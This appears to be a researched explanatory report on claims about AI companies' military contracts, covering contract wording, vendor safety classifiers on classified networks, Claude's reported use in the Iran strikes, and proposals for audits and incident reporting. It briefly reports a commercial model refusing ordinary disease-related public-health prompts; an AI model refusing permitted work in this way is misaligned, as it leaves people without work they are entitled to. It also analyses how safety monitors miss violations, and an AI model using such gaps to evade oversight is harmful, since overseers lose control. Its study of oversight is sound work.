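If the report is accurate, the parties agree that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", the usual wording for a binding ban. The condition about human oversight may also apply only to weapons, or to both weapons and surveillance. If it applies to both, the agreement would allow domestic mass surveillance that has appropriate human oversight and control.

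The agreement reportedly gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". But the reported wording mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published clauses don't.

A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company is "committed to the private and public sector consensus" against these uses "without appropriate human oversight" (*Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*). This statement describes Google's position and doesn't mention a contract term.

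#### xAI and the rest

In May, Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to OpenAI's. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* said more cautiously that the other seven companies had "presumably" accepted the same terms. Altman told staff he expected xAI to say to the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want", but a rival's prediction is very weak evidence of what xAI signed.

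### The Pentagon's demand for models without vendor limits

The Department of War (2026) AI strategy includes Hegseth's 9 January order for "any lawful use" language and also requires models free of vendors' "usage policy constraints". Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put the language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) explains that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard for military force in general, not a higher one specific to AI.

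A vendor that says its contract forbids a lawful military use is therefore claiming an exception to a written order. It may have negotiated one, or its contract may be older than the order. But more likely, the "ban" just repeats existing law. A journalist can check this by asking the vendor to name a lawful use that its contract forbids.

The order does not prove that every contract has the language, since offices can miss deadlines. Researchers could request the standard clause itself, and the better place to ask is the office of the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The signed memorandum makes that official responsible, although Defense One names the research and engineering chief.

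It is less clear whether the demand covers technical safeguards. A narrow reading of "usage policy constraints" includes only a vendor's written rules. Tillipman reads the phrase as also including the filters and refusals that enforce those rules. That seems closer to the demand's purpose, since a refusal stops a lawful use as effectively as a clause does. If Tillipman's reading is right, OpenAI's claim of full discretion over its safety stack conflicts with the strategy. The Pentagon may be tolerating this for now. Altman told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

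The strategy also affects the policies that OpenAI's clauses depend on. Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy, and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law. The memorandum doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, but a clause that applies only where "Department policy" requires human control could weaken if the board waived such a policy.

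Civilian agencies may be moving the same way. In March, Tillipman reported that GSA had proposed a clause requiring AI vendors to allow their systems to be used for any lawful government purpose. The draft would also bar those systems from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". If GSA adopts the clause, claims about safeguards in civilian contracts will need the same scrutiny.

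### How the claims hold up

A claim is "supported" if good evidence backs it, and "contradicted" if a published text or official record conflicts with it. It is "disputed" if it depends on wording that informed people read differently, and "uncheckable" if the text needed to check it isn't public.

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes | Supported | OpenAI published the clause |
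| OpenAI's published clauses ban all use of its models to direct autonomous weapons | Contradicted | The ban applies only where a rule requires human control |
| OpenAI's contract forbids mass domestic surveillance | Disputed | The March wording forbids intentional surveillance, but Laperruque and others doubt that it covers incidental collection or searches |
| The Pentagon has no legal authority to analyse commercial data at scale | Contradicted | A declassified report and the Pentagon's letter to Wyden, both cited by The Intercept |
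| OpenAI's contract excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies | Uncheckable | OpenAI reports an assurance but has published no clause |
| Changes in law or policy can't loosen OpenAI's terms | Uncheckable | Only one cited rule has a version date, and it concerns testing |
| OpenAI can terminate if the Pentagon breaks the terms | Uncheckable | The termination clause isn't public |
| OpenAI's agreement has more guardrails than any earlier classified one | Uncheckable | The full agreements aren't public |
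| Anthropic's earlier terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Supported | Court findings, though not the exact wording |
| Google's contract forbids mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Disputed | The reported wording is "should not", from one unnamed source, and Turner says it has no legal force |
| All eight vendors accepted the same terms | Uncheckable | Warren asked the Pentagon, and no answer is public |
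| The Pentagon ordered "any lawful use" language for all its AI contracts | Supported | The signed Department of War memorandum |
| Every Pentagon AI contract now has that language | Uncheckable | The deadline has passed, but most of the contracts aren't public |

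## Checking a claim about how safeguards work in use

Even the complete text of a contract shows only what the parties promised. If a clause requires OpenAI to monitor the military's use of its models, the monitoring software could still miss most violations or produce warnings that nobody reads. The Advana audit found a similar gap between policy and practice at the CDAO.

Public statements about safeguards tend to mix four claims, and each needs different evidence.

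| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Who holds the evidence | What outsiders have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the system is deployed, such as only in the cloud | Security approval papers and a full list of systems running the model | One device running its own copy | The Pentagon, the cloud provider and the vendor | Company statements and the networks named in announcements |
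| What the model refuses | Repeated tests of the version the military uses | The same tests, if the model complies | The Pentagon, cloud providers and sometimes the vendor | Tests of public versions |
| Who watches its use | Logs of warnings, with what reviewers did about each | Warnings that nobody reviewed, or reviewers without access | The Pentagon and any vendor staff with clearances | Company statements, and court evidence about Anthropic |
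| What the military has used it for | Prompts and answers, matched to records of operations | A record of a forbidden use | The Pentagon | Leaks and press reports |

Most of these claims are easier to refute than to confirm. One drone carrying an OpenAI model would disprove the "cloud only" claim, but confirming that claim would take a complete list of where the model runs.

### What a vendor can see on a classified network

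Classified networks are separate from the public internet, and only people with security clearances may use them. The vendor supplies a trained model, and the Pentagon or a contractor runs it on computers inside the network. Prompts and answers stay on that network, unless the agreement lets the vendor's cleared staff read them.

The best public evidence about a real deployment concerns Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't view the Pentagon's prompts. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor is more limited. It gives prompts a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Someone at the Pentagon or a contractor presumably can see them, so there may already be a record that an auditor could check.

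Anthropic also can't update a deployed model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before approving. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told the Washington appeals court that it has no "kill switch".

Anthropic had a reason to describe its access as small, because it was answering the charge that it could manipulate Claude on military networks (WJXT, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, 2026). OpenAI was trying to reassure critics of its own deal, so it had a reason to describe its access as large. Anthropic's account is much better supported, since it rests on unrebutted sworn testimony.

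A vendor can also learn about military uses informally. The Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic had questioned an operation refers to a remark an Anthropic executive made to a company that supplies software for operations. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but Michael still cited the remark as a reason to call Anthropic a risk. Other vendors may now be more reluctant to ask about military uses.

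### OpenAI's three technical claims

#### The models run only in the cloud

OpenAI says its classified deployment is "cloud-only", meaning the models run in data centres, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's computer. It argues that the models can't power fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model on the device.

The first part has some support. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon announced the May agreements for Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are among its security grades for cloud services. But approval for a cloud service doesn't rule out copies elsewhere.

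The argument about weapons is weaker. A drone can't use a model kept in a data centre after losing its radio link, but while the link works, the model could choose a target and other software could send the coordinates to the drone. A delay of a few seconds would matter for intercepting a missile but probably not for attacking a parked truck. Cloud-only deployment therefore rules out some autonomous weapons, but preventing the others depends on the contract and the filters.

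The claim also covers only this deployment. In the drone-swarm competition, OpenAI reportedly contributed an open-source model, which other companies can run on their own hardware.

#### OpenAI runs the safety stack

OpenAI says it has full control of the safety stack, which includes classifiers (programs that flag prompts or answers that seem to break a rule). It also says it isn't giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models. That doesn't rule out a model that refuses much less than the consumer version of ChatGPT, since such a model could still have had some safety training.

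To check the claim, an outsider would need to know which classifiers run on the classified network, whether they block a request or only record it, and who can change their settings. None of this is public, though the redacted "System Oversight" section of the February amendment might cover it.

Even a good classifier is limited because it analyses the text of a request, not the circumstances. A request to summarise the movements of people in an attached file may look the same whether they are foreign soldiers or Americans. The classifier also can't detect what an officer does with the answer.

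Rare violations are hard to find too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the military sends a million prompts a month and 100 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everything else would produce about 5,090 warnings, but only 90 would be real. Staff with security clearances would have to review about 170 warnings a day to find three violations, and the classifier would still miss ten violations a month.

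The number of reviewers matters. OpenAI says that cleared staff will be "in the loop", which could mean a team that reads every warning or a few researchers who occasionally advise on improvements. Staffing figures, access rights and a log of reviewers' decisions would show which it is.

#### OpenAI can verify that its red lines hold

OpenAI also said in February that its deployment "will enable us to independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. This is a claim about a future ability, not evidence that OpenAI has since verified anything.

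For the claim to be true, OpenAI would need to see the relevant prompts and answers, or at least get reliable warnings about them, and have enough staff with security clearances to review them. How independent the checks are depends on the Pentagon, which controls who gets onto its networks. If cleared staff found a violation, they usually couldn't tell the public.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's position on Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government told the court in March that giving Anthropic access to its "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure" would create an unacceptable risk. If OpenAI can run and update classifiers on classified systems, it has more influence over its deployed models than Anthropic had over Claude.

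One explanation is that the Pentagon trusts OpenAI more than Anthropic. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models and based their case on trust. Another explanation is that OpenAI's access is narrower than its blog post suggests. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the deals with Anthropic's competitors appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses their models, which slightly favours the second explanation. But outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim until someone releases the oversight terms or a cleared auditor reports on them.

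### Why tests of a public model may not carry over

Anyone can test the public versions of ChatGPT or Claude, as The Intercept did when it asked ChatGPT about drone strikes. But a government version can behave differently for several reasons:

- The vendor may have trained it to accept requests that the public version refuses.
- The agency or a contractor may have given it different standing instructions.
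- It may have different filters, as Claude Gov does.
- Other software may split a task into steps that look harmless on their own.
- It may be months older or newer than the public version.

Test results can depend on which version of a model is tested. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look like questions about weapons. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. A researcher who tested only the public version after that could have concluded that the agency still had the problem.

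OpenAI has at least three versions of its AI systems: consumer ChatGPT, the models on classified networks, and ChatGPT Mil, which the Pentagon added to GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026 for sensitive but unclassified work. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT Mil went through months of security testing before it was added. Security tests mainly show whether a system protects its data, so passing them is weak evidence of which requests the model refuses.

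More than three million people are eligible to use GenAI.mil, so someone may eventually leak the results of informal tests. These would be better evidence than tests of the consumer version, but they wouldn't show how the classified models behave. The gap may be growing, since Vincent reported in September that the Pentagon had begun deploying "military-tuned" models.

Public tests are more informative when the model complies. If consumer ChatGPT performs a task that OpenAI says its models refuse, a version built for the military will probably perform it too. We learn very little about the military version if consumer ChatGPT refuses.

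### What is known about Claude's use in Iran

#### The Wall Street Journal's report

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Wall Street Journal then reported that U.S. Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, had used Claude in the attack. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Journal's list of uses: "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

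The Journal's report is good evidence that Central Command used Claude, partly because CBS News found two sources of its own. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* summarises the CBS story and adds that the Pentagon hadn't said exactly how it was using the tool. *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Olson and Angelo, 2026) repeats the Journal's report, so it isn't further confirmation.

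Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement both gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products, so using Claude the next day did not breach the ban. Some coverage, including Angelo's, nevertheless describes the military as using Claude despite Trump's order.

The report also doesn't show that the military broke Anthropic's terms. "Target identification" comes closest to violating the ban on lethal autonomous warfare, but it could mean either that Claude drafted a list for analysts to check or that officers approved Claude's suggestions with hardly any checking. Since the report doesn't settle this, it isn't evidence that the safeguard worked either.

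#### Amodei's statement about the Minab strike

One missile strike on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei said he didn't know what role Claude had played. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that he also said the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

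His admission that he didn't know is credible. It was embarrassing for a company that advertises its concern for safety, and it matches the court's findings, although it also helped Anthropic's legal argument that it has no control over deployed models. His assurance about the policies is much less reliable because, without access to the Pentagon's records, he couldn't know whether a person had checked this target, or how carefully. He was probably describing how the process is supposed to work.

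Neither statement shows that Claude had any part in the strike. According to The Next Web, the Pentagon hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using a platform that runs Claude. But a targeting platform does many things, and Claude may not have contributed to every target. An average of one target every 86 seconds doesn't rule out careful review, because many teams could have worked at once, and some may have prepared their targets weeks earlier.

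Elese's *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cites a New York Times report that outdated targeting data may have led to a mistaken US strike. An AI model could have repeated such an error, or people could have made it without AI. Either way, a strike on the wrong building would probably not break a ban on autonomous warfare if a person had approved it. The strike raises serious questions about how the Pentagon checks its targets, but it isn't a clear test of either of Anthropic's red lines.

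Amnesty International USA later complained that there was still no information about AI's possible role in the targeting decision. The Pentagon could settle the matter with the target's file, the record of who approved the target, and any prompts that mentioned it.

#### Sources that add nothing

A public database of AI incidents can repeat press reports in a form that looks like separate evidence. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), an AI-generated entry, describes Claude as "reportedly involved" and notes that its exact use is uncertain. The entry's headline makes a much stronger claim than anything Amodei said.

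Asking Claude doesn't help either. The public version has no record of what copies on classified networks did, so it can only guess or repeat what it has read. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* describes the model expressing regret about helping to select targets and then mixing them up.

### Proposals for checking safeguards

People have proposed publishing the terms governing use, giving auditors access to logs, testing government versions independently, and requiring incident reports. Bills before Congress include parts of these proposals. The most important is the annual defense bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association, the AI rules in the Senate committee's draft largely follow Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*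 (U.S. Senate, 2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand separately introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

These rules weren't law in mid-October. The full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong guardrails.

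Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate draft would also ban lethal force without appropriate human judgment and the use of AI to track people in the United States. Readers should check the exceptions here too, because the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) describes a ban on mass surveillance, but the Coons–Reed text exempts activities that follow "applicable provisions of law".

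#### Publishing the terms on use

Publishing a company's contract would let anyone compare it with the company's claims, but wouldn't show whether the safeguards work. The security objection is that adversaries would learn what US forces won't do with AI. This is a weak reason to hide a general prohibition, because the Pentagon already publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, but a better reason to withhold an exception that names a mission. The commercial objection is that other customers could demand the same terms.

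Neither bill's reporting rules would make the terms public. The Coons–Reed bill would require an annual report to the congressional defense committees. Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deploys a category of "high-consequence" AI, and to describe the main safeguards in that notice. In extraordinary circumstances, the Pentagon could notify them up to 48 hours after deployment.

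#### Giving auditors access to logs

Logs are the best evidence of how the military uses a model, but inspectors general's access to them helps only if detailed logs exist. Gillibrand's bill would require logs good enough for oversight and investigations before the Pentagon deploys high-consequence AI, which includes AI that supports decisions about lethal targets. The Senate committee's draft would require covered systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

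An enemy or spy who obtained the prompt logs would learn what the military is planning. Keeping the logs on the classified network and sending cleared auditors to them would reduce this risk. Vendors may also worry that the logs reveal how their filters work, but an auditor could leave those details out of a public report.

Toh and Mullins quote Michael's broader objection that a private company shouldn't control the military's rules and policies. This is an argument against letting vendors do the checking, but it applies much less to an inspector general, who works inside the department.

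Auditors would do better to read the prompts with the highest risk scores as well as a random sample. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and found no violations, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. With a million prompts a month, that could still mean almost 1,000 violations each month.

#### Testing government versions independently

The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model by giving it realistic prompts and comparing the answers with set baselines and human responses. The tests are independent of Anthropic, which doesn't run or supervise them, but not of the Pentagon, which may want a model that rarely refuses. It is unclear whether the tests include requests that the contract forbids.

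The Coons–Reed bill would give the job of ensuring realistic tests to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester. It would also require a plan for monitoring each system before the military fields it. There are three reasons to doubt how much this would achieve:

- The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.
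- Approval would last three years and extend to "substantially similar" systems. AI companies replace their models much faster than that, and a small change in training can affect what a model refuses.
- The bill exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon might apply this to a language model that only suggests targets.

Outside testers would need clearances, and their results could show an adversary how to manipulate the model. Companies might object to giving outsiders access to unreleased models. A cleared laboratory could run the tests inside the government and publish only overall scores, such as the share of forbidden surveillance requests that the model refused.

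#### Reporting incidents

The Senate committee's draft would set up a "centralized incident reporting repository" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). It would collect data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so the Pentagon and perhaps auditors could spot patterns across models and units.

Officials may object that a list of failures would reveal weaknesses, and vendors may object that it would damage their reputations. Both objections apply more to a public database than to a classified one with published totals. Getting people to report is a harder problem, because an officer who admits a near miss may risk their career.

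The definition of an incident matters even more. If an analyst used a model for a forbidden search of Americans' data and the model worked perfectly, there would be no system failure to record. The definition in Gillibrand's bill covers stolen models, tampering with safety filters, and dangerous behaviour that the vendor hadn't disclosed. It doesn't list breaches of the limits on use, although the defense secretary could add other kinds of incident. To check a safeguard claim, Congress would need to make those breaches reportable.
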